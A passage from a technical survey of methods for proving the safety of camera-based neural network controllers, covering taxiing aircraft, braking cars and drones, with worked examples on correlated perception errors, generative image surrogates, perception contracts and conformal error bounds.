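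0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and at best it is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires 60 per cent certainty blocks it.

On a 16-state version of the taxiing task with TaxiNet's real error data, the aircraft failed in 25.5 per cent of 20-step runs. In another 21.5 per cent, the shield got stuck because it blocked every action. A simpler shield that used single percentages instead of ranges failed in 35.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 15.5 per cent. Scarbro and Mangal also tried the method of *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), in which the network outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. On simulated taxiing data, its safest setting failed in 12.5 per cent of runs but got stuck in 85.5 per cent. A shield can't make up for a network that is wrong this often, but getting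 stuck is much better than failing, because the aircraft can stop and call the pilot instead of leaving the taxiway.

### Errors that last

The Markov chain draws a new reading at every step, so it treats errors as independent. Low sun can make them correlated, as thick smoke did for the obstacle detector described earlier.

Suppose that on one drive in ten the sun shines straight into the camera, and TaxiNet then classifies every picture as centred and heading left. On the other nine drives, it errs just often enough for the overall percentages to match the published matrices. This is possible because, in those matrices, the network classifies each true position as centred, and each true heading as left, at least 10 per cent of the time. On a drive with glare, the controller turns right twice and the aircraft always breaks the heading limit. The true chance of a violation within two steps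 is then about 10 per cent, ten times what the model gives. The confusion matrices are the same because, like accuracy per frame, they do not record the order of the pictures.

Confidence intervals do not help either. With 1,972 pictures of right-pointing aircraft, the interval for the rate of misreading them as pointing left is about 9 to 12 per cent, but in the glare the misreading happens every time. A shield that tracks the aircraft's position could make even worse errors, since it would treat each picture as independent evidence. In the heading matrix, a "left" reading is nine times as likely from a left-pointing aircraft as from a right-pointing one. Three such readings in a row would therefore multiply the odds that the aircraft is pointing left by about 700, even if one patch of glare caused all three.

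The guard depends on the same assumption, that each picture fails the check independently. Ten rejections in a row would then happen about once in 30 million attempts, and Păsăreanu and colleagues take this low chance of aborting as a sign that the fail-safe works well. If glare makes pictures fail, the system will reject all ten and hand over to the pilot, perhaps on every sunny evening, which is safe but much less convenient than the model predicts. If the rules do not detect glare, the guard lets every picture through.

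Simulations of road driving also suggest that the duration of errors matters more than their frequency. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle and sometimes failed to detect it. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75 per cent, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a car's perception is safe, therefore bounds the probability of dangerous sequences of errors, with a separate calculation for each condition that could cause them. The equivalent for TaxiNet would be to measure one confusion matrix with glare and another without it, and to model glare as persisting from one step to the next. This would require identifying glare, and every other condition that matters, in advance.

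### Searching for failures with simulator images

A simulator can show where lasting errors occur. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) studied another taxiing network, trained on pictures from the X-Plane flight simulator. Using images from a camera on the right wing, it steered a simulated Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 metres a second. They counted the aircraft as unsafe once it was 10 metres from the centre line.

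Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, finds the starting states from which the aircraft will end up somewhere unsafe. For each state s, it computes

V(s) = the smallest value of l along the path that starts at s

where l is the distance to the unsafe region, negative inside it. If V(s) is zero or less, the aircraft will leave the runway from there. The program finds V by solving a differential equation on a grid of states, so it needs to know the steering command only at the grid points. Chakraborty and Bansal had X-Plane draw the picture at each of about a million points and ran the network on it, which meant they needed no formula for h.

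The network failed most often near the sides of the runway when the aircraft was pointing outwards, because little of the runway was in view. It also did worse to the right of the centre line, where the wing camera captured less of the runway. Păsăreanu and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in Boeing's network and suspected that the camera caused it.

The unsafe region was unusually large around a point 110 metres along the runway, where the network mistook a marking at the side for the centre line and steered towards it until the aircraft left the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the pictures with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely. In a confusion matrix, these misreadings would be a small fraction of the total, spread evenly over the whole runway, even though in the simulator they happened one after another in the same place. An attacker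 could paint a marking that causes the same error.

Darkness made the aircraft safer at that spot, because the network could no longer detect the marking. But when the aircraft started near the left edge at 190 metres, the network could not detect the centre line at night and steered off the runway, although it handled the same start in the morning. A single error rate for "night" would have averaged these two results.

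The same method found failures in a wheeled robot that crosses simulated offices using a colour camera. The robot clipped table corners, tried to pass through gaps that were too narrow, and drove into a glass door because the floor was visible behind it. It also drove into one wall, but when Chakraborty and Bansal recoloured that wall in the picture to match another wall, the network produced a sensible path.

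The taxiing analysis took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a full run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. Someone who only wants examples of failure doesn't need to simulate every grid point. A random search found the runway-marking problem after an average of 145 runs, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds a run. Unlike the random search, the grid analysis maps all the unsafe starting states, which makes clusters of them easy to notice.

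The map is still an approximation. It covers one simulated runway at two times of day. Neighbouring grid points are 22 centimetres, 1.5 metres and about half a degree apart, so a small failure region could lie between them. An image generator trained on the taxiing task, like the one Akinwande and colleagues tested, could in principle let a verifier cover the states in between.

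## A car braking by camera, with images produced by a learned model

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a neural network to generate the image a taxiing Cessna's wing camera would capture from any given position and heading. They connected the output of this image generator, which researchers call a surrogate, to the input of the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network maps position and heading to a steering angle, so a verifier can analyse it like a controller that has no camera. Later teams applied the idea to a car that brakes for an obstacle, where the images are harder to generate and the proofs take far more computation.

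### How the generator works

The generator is one half of a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), and the only half the verifier needs. It receives a state and a few random numbers and outputs a picture. The other half, the discriminator, receives a picture and a state and outputs the probability that the picture is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real pictures from generated ones, and the generator to produce pictures that pass as real. Because the discriminator also receives the state, a realistic picture of the runway from the wrong angle does not pass.

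The random numbers, called the latent z, account for differences between pictures of the same state. In the taxiing task, the state is the aircraft's sideways position and heading, but not its distance along the runway, so two pictures of the same state can differ in whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Katz and colleagues used two latent numbers, each between −1 and 1. Nobody chooses what either number means or can tell in advance which values will produce a dash.

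The training set was 10,000 pictures of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, taken from the X-Plane flight simulator and shrunk to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. The first generator reproduced these well but had layers that most verification tools could not handle, so the team trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 units, to copy its output. When they instead trained the simpler network directly against the discriminator, it drew only the gaps between the runway dashes. This is a common failure called mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of picture that pass as real.

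The proof divides the states into 16,384 cells (128 × 128). A verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles for each cell over the whole range of the latent, and the dynamics then determined every cell that the aircraft could reach next. An aircraft that starts on this runway with a small heading error never leaves it and is near the centre line within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards.

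### One braking step by hand

A toy example shows how bounds pass through a generator, a controller and the dynamics. Suppose the generator draws only two pixels, one at the edge of the obstacle and one on the road:

p₁ = 0.02d + 0.01z

p₂ = 0.3 + 0.01z

Here d is the distance in metres, and the latent z, between −1 and 1, makes the whole picture darker or brighter. The perception network estimates the distance from the contrast between the pixels:

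d̂ = 50(p₁ − p₂) + 15

The car in the earlier example is between 19.8 and 20.4 metres from the obstacle and moving at 12.0 to 12.3 metres a second. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through each formula. The first pixel lies between 0.386 and 0.418 and the second between 0.29 and 0.31. Their difference therefore lies between 0.076 and 0.128, and the estimated distance between 18.8 and 21.4 metres.

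The controller brakes just hard enough to stop 5 metres short, which takes a deceleration of v² / (2(d̂ − 5)). The lowest value is 12.0² / (2 × 16.4) = 4.39 metres per second squared and the highest is 12.3² / (2 × 13.8) = 5.48. After 0.05 seconds, the distance is between 19.19 and 19.80 metres and the speed is between 11.73 and 12.08 metres per second. The range of speeds has widened from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second.

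Much of this widening is unnecessary. Substituting the pixel formulas into the estimate makes z cancel and leaves d̂ = d, so the brightness has no effect on the braking. With the exact estimate, the speed would lie between 11.74 and 12.07, and the range would widen by only 0.02. Interval arithmetic does not capture the cancellation because, as with the passing cloud, it treats each pixel separately. A verifier that analyses the generator and controller as one network can preserve part of the relationship between the pixels, though in real networks the cancellation is rarely complete.

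### Why a crawling car could not be proved safe

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, turned the braking problem into a benchmark. The car starts up to 60 metres from a stopped vehicle, travelling at up to 30 metres a second, and must stop before reaching it. A generator produces each picture from the distance and four latent numbers. The pictures are greyscale and measure 32 by 32 pixels, eight times as many pixels as in the taxiing task. A perception network estimates the distance from the picture, and a small controller uses that estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times a second.

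The starting states form a grid of 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres a second. In simulations from 5,000 random starts per cell, the car crashed at least once in 3,463 cells. The other cells might be safe, but analysing one control step at a time did not prove any of them safe, not even the one where the car starts 60 metres away and barely moving.

The reason is that the method records only which cells the car can reach. At 0.3 metres a second, the car covers at most 1.5 centimetres in a step, which can carry it just over the border into the next cell. The next step then has to allow for the car being anywhere in that cell, including the far side, 60 centimetres closer to the obstacle. The method rounds the speed back up to 0.3 metres a second in the same way. After about a hundred such steps, or five seconds, the car in the analysis has moved 60 metres and hit the obstacle.

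Cai and colleagues reduced the error in two ways. They added the equations of motion to the network as a final layer, so that the verifier bounds the next distance and speed directly and keeps each braking command matched to its state. They also unrolled the loop by chaining several copies of the generator, controller and dynamics into one long network and rounding to the grid only at the end. With two copies, they proved 384 cells safe, and with three, they proved 2,669. The remaining 3,868 cells, nearly 39 per cent, stayed undecided. The three-copy analysis took 374 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), and a fourth copy would have made the network too large to be practical.

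Lowering the control rate made the car easier to verify. The undecided share fell to 7.4 per cent at 10 control steps a second and 3.5 per cent at 5, because the car crosses more of a cell in each step and the analysis rounds less often. But the controller became slightly worse, with 1.7 and 4.4 per cent more crash cells respectively. Choosing the control rate that allows the most of the system to be proved safe would therefore make the car less safe.

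### Removing the latent

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the remaining looseness to the latent. They argue that training uses the latent to produce variety, whereas a proof needs the exact image for each state. Because the latent's values have no physical meaning, nobody can say what range a proof should cover, and a wide range enlarges the reachable sets.

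The two earlier papers support the complaint about ranges. Katz and colleagues cut theirs from ±1 to ±0.8 after their first verification results showed that the generator produced flawed images near the ends. They checked that the smaller range still matched the training images almost as well. Cai and colleagues used a much narrower range. They describe the generator's four numbers as drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but their proof covers only values within ±0.01. A single number falls in that range about 0.8 per cent of the time, and all four do so about four times in a billion, so the proof covers almost none of the variety that the generator can produce.

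Geng and colleagues remove the latent, so that their generator draws exactly one picture for each state. The pictures have 96 by 96 grey pixels. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

L = L_picture + λ(C(ô) − C(o))²

The first term measures how far the generated picture ô is from the true picture o, with extra weight on dark pixels, which usually show the objects that matter. The second measures how far the controller's action on the generated picture is from its action on the true one, and λ is 0.001. The second term penalises a generator that gets nearly every pixel right but blurs the one edge the controller relies on. It also fits the generator to one controller, so the generator may need retraining whenever the controller changes.

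The first tests used three standard simulated tasks. For a pole balanced on a cart, the verifier certified 85 per cent of the starting cells from which the simulated system succeeded, compared with 76 per cent with a cGAN. For a swinging pendulum, the figures were 93 and 76 per cent. A revised version of the paper adds a braking task in the CARLA driving simulator and reports reachable sets 2 to 637 times smaller than those from a cGAN with the same verifier.

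This braking task is much narrower than Cai and colleagues' benchmark, since the car starts 6 to 8 metres from the obstacle at 6 to 6.4 metres a second. Even so, when brake strength and drag are also uncertain, the best method leaves 56 per cent of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds. The camera and controller cause most of the looseness (84 per cent for the larger starting sets), and the equations of motion cause the rest.

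The pole and pendulum tests favour removing the latent because the simulator draws those pictures from the state alone, which leaves no variation for a latent to represent. On a road, the same distance of 20 metres can produce thousands of different pictures. A generator trained on squared error that can produce only one picture for each distance will tend towards their average. In the two-pixel example, removing the latent z gives the exact estimate and loses nothing. But if glare brightened the obstacle's pixel by 0.02 and left the road unchanged, the network would place the obstacle a metre too far away, and a proof without a latent would not cover that picture. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

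### A latent that stands for the sun

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent but give it a physical meaning. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, the latent is the height of the sun, from 0 degrees at the horizon to 90 degrees overhead. They recorded 240 simulated approaches in CARLA, noting the state and the sun's height for every picture. They then trained the generator to reproduce each picture from those numbers, which requires no discriminator.

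The generator turns the state into a coarse grid of 4 by 4 cells and doubles the resolution three times to reach 32 by 32 pixels. The latent enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts each layer of the picture:

x′ = (1 + γ(z))x + β(z)

Here x is a value in the picture, and γ and β are linear functions learned in training. The state therefore determines where things are, and the sun mostly changes their brightness and colour. The generator has about 29,000 parameters and takes about 30 seconds to train.

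The researchers measured fidelity by comparing generated pictures with recorded ones that their own generators had not trained on. In the table, pixel error is the root-mean-square difference on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Structural similarity is 1 for identical pictures.

| Task | Generator | Adjustable constants | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
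| Taxiing | Akinwande and colleagues | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The braking comparison probably puts the older generators at a slight disadvantage. Cai and colleagues did not publish their training pictures, which may have shown different scenes. The new colour generator also received the true height of the sun for each picture, while the old one's latent was set to the middle of the range. Even the best braking result is a rough likeness, since an error of 0.118 is about 30 of the 255 steps between black and white. All the recorded pictures came from simulators, so the table contains no evidence about a real camera.

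### Resolving the benchmark

The verification procedure of Akinwande and colleagues takes each of the 10,000 cells through up to five stages, from cheap to expensive:

1. Simulate 5,000 random starts and latents. If any run crashes, mark the whole cell unsafe.
2. Compute bounds on the pictures, the braking commands and the next states, step by step. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed reaches zero before the lowest possible distance does.
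3. If that fails, tighten the bounds by adjusting them numerically, and split the cell into as many as 36 smaller ones (144 for three cells of the grey version).
4. Unroll several steps and bound them together, much as Cai and colleagues did.
5. Work backwards from the collision to find which states could still lead to it, and check that none of them is in the forward set.

The bounds build on a verifier from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). The verifier represents the network and the equations of motion as one graph, which preserves the relationships between steps. When the bounds are too loose, it can split the range of states or the network's internal units.

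With the grey generator that Cai and colleagues had released, the procedure settled every cell, with 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe. The backward stage alone settled 3,774. Unrolling settled only three, and the team does not yet know why. The full run took 1,043 GPU-hours. The 2,669 cells that the earlier method had proved safe took less than 10 of those, and nearly all the rest went on the cells it had left undecided.

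Most of the unsafe cells have little to do with perception. Full braking decelerates this car at 2.53 + 5.40 = 7.93 metres per second squared, and by a rough calculation about 3,300 of the cells contain starts from which even full braking could not stop the car in time. The camera and the controller together account for fewer than 200 other unsafe cells.

On the colour benchmark, with their own generator, they have so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found 3,498 unsafe, using 550 GPU-hours. Of the other 1,825 cells, all but three have yet to be analysed. If those are as hard to analyse as the last cells of the grey version, the whole benchmark will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

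To get this far, they replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. The original uses attention layers, which relate every part of a picture to every other part and are difficult to bound. In a trial of about 10 GPU-hours each, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the simple network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. Here too, the network that was easier to prove safe was less accurate, with an average distance error of 38 centimetres compared with 17 for the attention network.

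When a latent has a physical meaning, the condition proved is easy to understand: the car is safe whatever the height of the sun. It is also clear that the model leaves out rain, fog, dirt on the lens and the colour of the obstacle. The model blurs any variation that the sun does not explain into a single picture. This approach seems better than either alternative because an engineer can add a named condition to the model when it turns out to matter, although each addition widens the set of pictures that the verifier has to cover.

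### Training a controller that is easier to verify

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this work by sampling starting states at random instead of trying to cover them all. They can do this because a developer can collect typical starting states. They still require safety for every value of the latent, because nobody knows how often each kind of weather or lighting will occur.

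If V of N sampled starts pass verification, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start is safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

The study used 2,000 starts and 95 per cent confidence, which makes the subtracted term 0.03. If 1,900 starts pass, the guarantee is 92 per cent, and even if all 2,000 pass, it is only 97 per cent. Guaranteeing 99.9 per cent with this formula would take at least 1.8 million starts.

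They also train the controller so that more starts pass. They begin with a controller that already drives well. For a batch of starts, a verifier bounds how far the vehicle could stray over the next K steps for any latent, and training adjusts the controller to narrow those bounds without losing performance. A queue stores the hardest starts for reuse, and K grows during training. The team tested the method in simulation on a taxiing aircraft, a car keeping its lane and a drone avoiding an obstacle, and also on a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. The method gave higher guaranteed probabilities of safety than three other methods of training safe controllers.

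For the real car, they adapted a generator from the CARLA experiment using 400 photographs they had labelled by hand. Theirs is the only one of these studies to use a real camera, though at just 8 by 16 pixels. A drawback is that they use the same generator for training and for the proof. Training could make the controller steady on features that only generated pictures have, which would raise the guaranteed probability without making the car any safer.

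### From the generator to the camera

A proof about a surrogate covers only the images the surrogate can generate. The mode-collapsed runway generator never produced the dashes of the centre line, so a proof using it would have covered only an aircraft that never sees them. Even the good generator covered only a 200-metre stretch starting about 300 metres down the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal studied a very similar taxiing network and found that a marking about 110 metres along a runway led the aircraft off the runway.

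Ma and colleagues state the premise that would close this gap. For every state s and every set of conditions e, there must be a latent z such that

‖h(s, e) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

where h is the real camera and g the generator. In words, every picture the camera could take must lie within a distance ε of some picture that the generator can draw for the same state. The verifier then has to cover all pictures within ε of any generated one. If it does, the real camera's first picture is among those covered, so the real braking command lies within the computed range and so does the next state, and the argument repeats at every step. A proof with the generator then holds for the camera too.

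Judging by the fidelity figures, this would be hard. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a typical error of 0.118 in each adds up to a distance of 0.118 × √3,072 = 6.5. Turning 14 pixels from black to white changes a picture by about the same amount. A distant car can cover fewer pixels than that, so the verifier would have to include pictures from which the car is missing, and no controller would brake for it in those pictures. ε would have to be larger still, because it has to hold for the worst picture and 6.5 is only a typical error.

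Ma and colleagues test their premise by searching for the best latent for each picture in a test set and averaging the remaining errors. The average falls as they increase the latent from 2 numbers to 64, whereas Geng and colleagues would recommend a smaller latent for a tight proof. But the premise concerns the largest error, and the average can be small even if the error is large for one rare kind of picture, such as a wet road under a low sun. The conference paper gives no value for ε.

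| Study | Evidence connecting generator and camera | Does the proof use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Distance from each training picture to the nearest generated one | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Side-by-side examples | No |
| Geng and colleagues, first version | A 95 per cent bound on the gap between the two systems' paths | Yes |
| Geng and colleagues, revised | Measured errors in pictures, actions and paths | No |
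| Akinwande and colleagues | Average error on held-out pictures | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Average error on test pictures | It assumes a bound on the largest error |

None of these studies establishes a bound that holds for every image. A crash found with the generator is more useful, because someone can set up the same distance and speed and see whether the real car crashes too.

A bound on the controller's actions would be easier to meet than one on pixels, since a badly drawn sky does no harm if the car brakes the same. It would be enough that, for every s and e, some latent gives

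|C(h(s, e)) − C(g(s, z))| ≤ η

The proof would then widen each range of braking commands by η. For example, a car might be 20 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 12 metres a second, and always brake at 4.8 metres per second squared or more with the generator. If η is 0.2, the real car brakes at 3.7 or more and still stops, with about 35 centimetres to spare. The second term in Geng and colleagues' training reduces this kind of error on the training pictures. But establishing η for all conditions would again require camera pictures from all of them.

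The first version of Geng and colleagues' paper uses a sample of runs to support a weaker claim. They ran the system from random starting points, once with the simulator's pictures and once with generated ones, and recorded the largest gap between the two paths for each start. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a sample of past errors into a bound with a chosen probability, to calculate a limit that the gap in a new run will stay within 95 per cent of the time. They enlarged the final reachable set by that amount.

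This hardly mattered for a car climbing a hill, where the share of successful cells that the verifier could certify fell from 96 to 94 per cent. The share fell from 93 to 65 per cent for the pendulum, and from 85 to 13 per cent for the pole on its cart, where small errors grow quickly. The revised version leaves such a transfer to future work. The 95 per cent also applies only to runs like those in the sample, so a bound from runs recorded at noon would not cover the same car at dusk.

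## Bounding the perception error instead of modelling the image

A surrogate that matches the camera pixel by pixel in every kind of weather is probably out of reach, but a controller that acts on a distance estimate does not need the pixels. When a separate perception network estimates the state, engineers can leave images out of the proof and write the network's output as

ŷ = y + v

where y is the true value, ŷ is the estimate and v is the perception error. They then prove that the machine is safe for every v within a stated bound. The sensor map h, the environmental conditions e and the network itself affect the proof only through that bound.

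For the braking car, which aims to stop 5 metres short of where the obstacle appears to be, such a proof takes a few lines. Suppose the network never places the obstacle more than 4 metres too far away. In the worst case, the error is 4 metres at every step, and the car stops 1 metre short of the real obstacle. Whenever the error is smaller, the car brakes harder and stops sooner. It therefore stops in time whether the errors are constant, random or bunched together, as long as it starts with enough room to brake. The hard part is showing that the error never exceeds 4 metres in any of the conditions the car will meet.

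### Staying close to the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, used this approach to give what they believe was the first guarantee of its kind for a vision-based control system. They had to deal with a circular dependency. A network's error is usually small near the states in its training data and may be large elsewhere, so a bound holds only if the machine stays near those states. But whether it stays near them depends on the error. Two inequalities describe the circle:

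error ≤ R + S × distance

distance ≤ D + G × error

The distance here is how far the machine is from the nearest training state. R is the largest error on the training pictures, and S is the most the error can grow per metre of distance. D is how far the machine would stray with perfect perception, and G is how strongly the controller turns errors into straying. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

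error ≤ (R + SD) / (1 − SG)

provided that SG is less than 1. (The paper's version omits the S before D, apparently by mistake.) If R is 0.1 metres, S is 0.5, D is 0.2 metres and G is 0.8, the error is at most 0.33 metres and the machine stays within 0.47 metres of its training states. If G is 2, SG equals 1 and there is no limit, because each error can push the machine far enough off course to cause another of the same size. Engineers therefore look for a controller with a small G, although such a controller follows its intended path less closely.

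The argument depends on S, so it assumes that the error changes smoothly as the machine moves. Dean and colleagues estimated S by taking extra pictures around each training position and recording the steepest change, which assumes that nothing abrupt happens between the samples. A detector that suddenly loses an obstacle in the glare of headlights has no useful S. Dean and colleagues' main analysis also assumes that the picture depends only on the state, so it leaves out changes in the light.

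Dean and colleagues tested the idea in the CARLA simulator, where a vehicle followed a repeating path using images from a dashboard camera. One version used a network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched landmarks against about 200 reference images. The vehicle stayed near the training path with their controllers, but with two standard designs it drifted away until perception failed. Landmark matching can fail abruptly, so it may not be smooth in the required sense, but they saw no such failures with their controllers.

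### A safety margin inside the controller

A related method checks each action as the machine moves. It uses a control barrier function B, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller may let B shrink, but only at a rate that falls to zero as B does, so the machine never crosses the edge. For example, a robot that can set its speed u directly might have to stay at least 2 metres from a wall it is approaching. If d is its distance from the wall, then B = d − 2, and one possible rule is u ≤ 0.5(d − 2), which allows up to 9 metres a second at a distance of 20 metres.

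Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for perception error. If the estimate d̂ can be wrong by up to ε, the robot's rule becomes

u ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 2 − ε)

With an ε of 3 metres, the robot in this example treats the wall as 3 metres nearer, so its speed limit at an estimated 20 metres drops to 7.5 metres a second. In general, the margin is ε multiplied by constants that limit how quickly the terms of the rule change with the state, so the method also requires those terms to vary smoothly. Part of the margin can grow with the size of the action, because an error in the state may also mean misjudging what a strong push will do. The proof also assumes that every image corresponds to exactly one state, which is false when fog hides the wall.

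The same mathematics gives the largest error that the controller can tolerate in each state, and from this a rule for collecting training data. If ε_max is that tolerance, the number n of training examples near the state must satisfy

n > (σ / (ε_max − b))²

where σ measures the noise in the training labels and b is the part of the error that extra examples nearby do not remove. With σ = 1 and b = 0.05, a tolerance of 0.15 requires more than 100 nearby examples, and a tolerance of 0.10 requires more than 400. Developers should therefore collect the most data where the machine has the least room for error, which may not be where it spends most of its time.

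In a simulated test, a Segway had to keep its tilt within limits. A regression model, simpler than a neural network and trained on 800 labelled pictures, estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a fixed camera's pictures. The Segway left the safe region with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside with the measurement-robust version. Each version was run once, from the same starting point. In the safe run, the estimation error reached 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit of 0.2, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover that run.

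### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign turned the error bound into a specification that engineers can test. A perception contract M gives, for each state s, a set M(s) of estimates that the network may return. If N is the network, the contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: N(h(s, e)) is in M(s) for every state s and all the stated conditions e.
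- Correctness: the machine stays safe even if, at every step, the network returns the worst estimate in M(s).

A very large M(s) easily satisfies conformance but usually fails correctness, because it allows estimates that would cause a crash. If M(s) is very small, correctness is easier to satisfy, but the network's estimates usually fall outside the set, so conformance fails. When a contract meets both conditions, safety follows by induction. The first estimate lies in M(s), so the next state is also covered by the correctness proof, and the same reasoning applies from there. The correctness proof uses only the contract and the dynamics, so it doesn't depend on the size of the network.

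Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Their method only requires running the actual perception software on sample pictures, whereas the geometric landing models describe how the picture forms. The software uses a neural network to find known points on the runway, then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The approach starts about 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres, and the aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes or abandon the landing.

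The test conditions varied in general brightness (from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal) and sun angle. The program, DaRePC, first learns a contract from pictures sampled across all these conditions. For each state, it fits a typical estimate and a radius around that estimate large enough to contain a chosen share of the samples. It then computes the aircraft's reachable set under the contract.

If the set stays within the boxes, the program stops. If the set lies entirely outside a box at some moment, the program reports a failure. If the set is partly outside, the program splits the range of starting positions, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates were far from the truth, and learns a new contract for the conditions that remain.

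They wanted the contract to contain at least 90 per cent of estimates. To be 99.9 per cent confident of measuring that share to within one percentage point, they needed

n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

samples, and used 40,000. After 12 refinements, the program found a contract that proved the landing safe and contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates.

The program removed most conditions with a brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a group of conditions with nearly normal brightness and the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, where glare hid the runway points from the network. At the same sun angles, some darker scenes remained in the safe set because the sunlight made up for the low brightness. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could have missed both effects.

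All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions broke it. When the starting heights ranged from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122, the program found a combination of starting positions and lighting in which all 30 test landings failed.

By definition, the contract must contain every estimate, but in the 30 safe landings it contained only 98.6 per cent of about 30,000, leaving an average of 14 per landing outside. One landing also left the computed reachable set. The condition on which the proof depends therefore failed in practice, even though every landing succeeded. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

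In a second study, of a simulated drone flying through gates, the contract contained a smaller share of the samples, 72.4 per cent after 23 refinements. All 20 test flights in the safe conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside them failed. The drone's perception software also uses earlier pictures, so its estimate depends on more than the present state. Li and colleagues partly allowed for this by collecting samples along the intended path, but the contract does not include this history, the kind of omission that mattered in Tempe.

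### Acting on what the estimate leaves open

A perception contract takes the true state as its input, but that state is unknown while the robot is moving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore reverses the contract. Its inverse contract is a small network that takes a drone's own state and the perceived position of a landing pad, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position or are large, because an ellipsoid the size of the room would always contain the pad but be useless.

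In tests, a real drone had to switch off its motors within a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high at the pad. If the ellipsoid fitted in the box, the drone landed. Otherwise, it flew towards the pad as far as the ellipsoid's surface and took another measurement. It landed correctly in all ten trials, whereas a version that treated each estimate as correct failed in nine.

The main source of error was a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the drone. Sun and colleagues increased this delay by storing more pictures in the camera's buffer, keeping the camera, drone and room the same. The true position fell outside the ellipsoid in 0.19 per cent of measurements with one stored picture, as in training, and in 11.05 per cent with five.

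In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra applied a similar idea to cars. Their software computes a set of states that could have produced the current estimate and acts as if the riskiest of them were true. If the estimate puts the vehicle ahead at 26 metres but the set runs from 18 to 30, the car brakes as if the distance were 18. This is safe if the true distance is in the set, because braking hard enough for a near obstacle is also enough for a farther one.

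The simulations covered 54 combinations of road shape, weather and controller. With the true distances and lane positions, the car was safe in all of them. With learned perception it was unsafe in 45, all in fog and rain, and the correction made 33 of those safe. In the other 12, the true state was outside the set at some point. Corrected runs took 2.8 per cent longer on average than runs with the true values, so the car did not avoid crashes simply by driving very slowly.

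The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in every less risky one. This assumption is reasonable for braking but can fail for steering. If the car might be near either edge of its lane, a sharp turn that saves it at the left edge would take it off the road at the right edge. Miao and colleagues' risk measure depends on the distance from the lane's centre and does not determine which way to turn.

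### How a sample of errors becomes a bound

The bound on v has to come from data, and a network's largest error in a sample says little by itself about the next error. Conformal prediction, the statistical method mentioned earlier for comparing real and generated paths, supplies a probability. Engineers record N errors in a calibration set, which they have not used for training, and sort them from smallest to largest. To cover a new error with probability 1 − α, they take the one in position

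k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and 95 per cent confidence, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.3 metres, the next one will be at most 1.3 metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

If the new error comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size, and 95 of those places are within the bound. The errors can follow any distribution, as long as they are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability.

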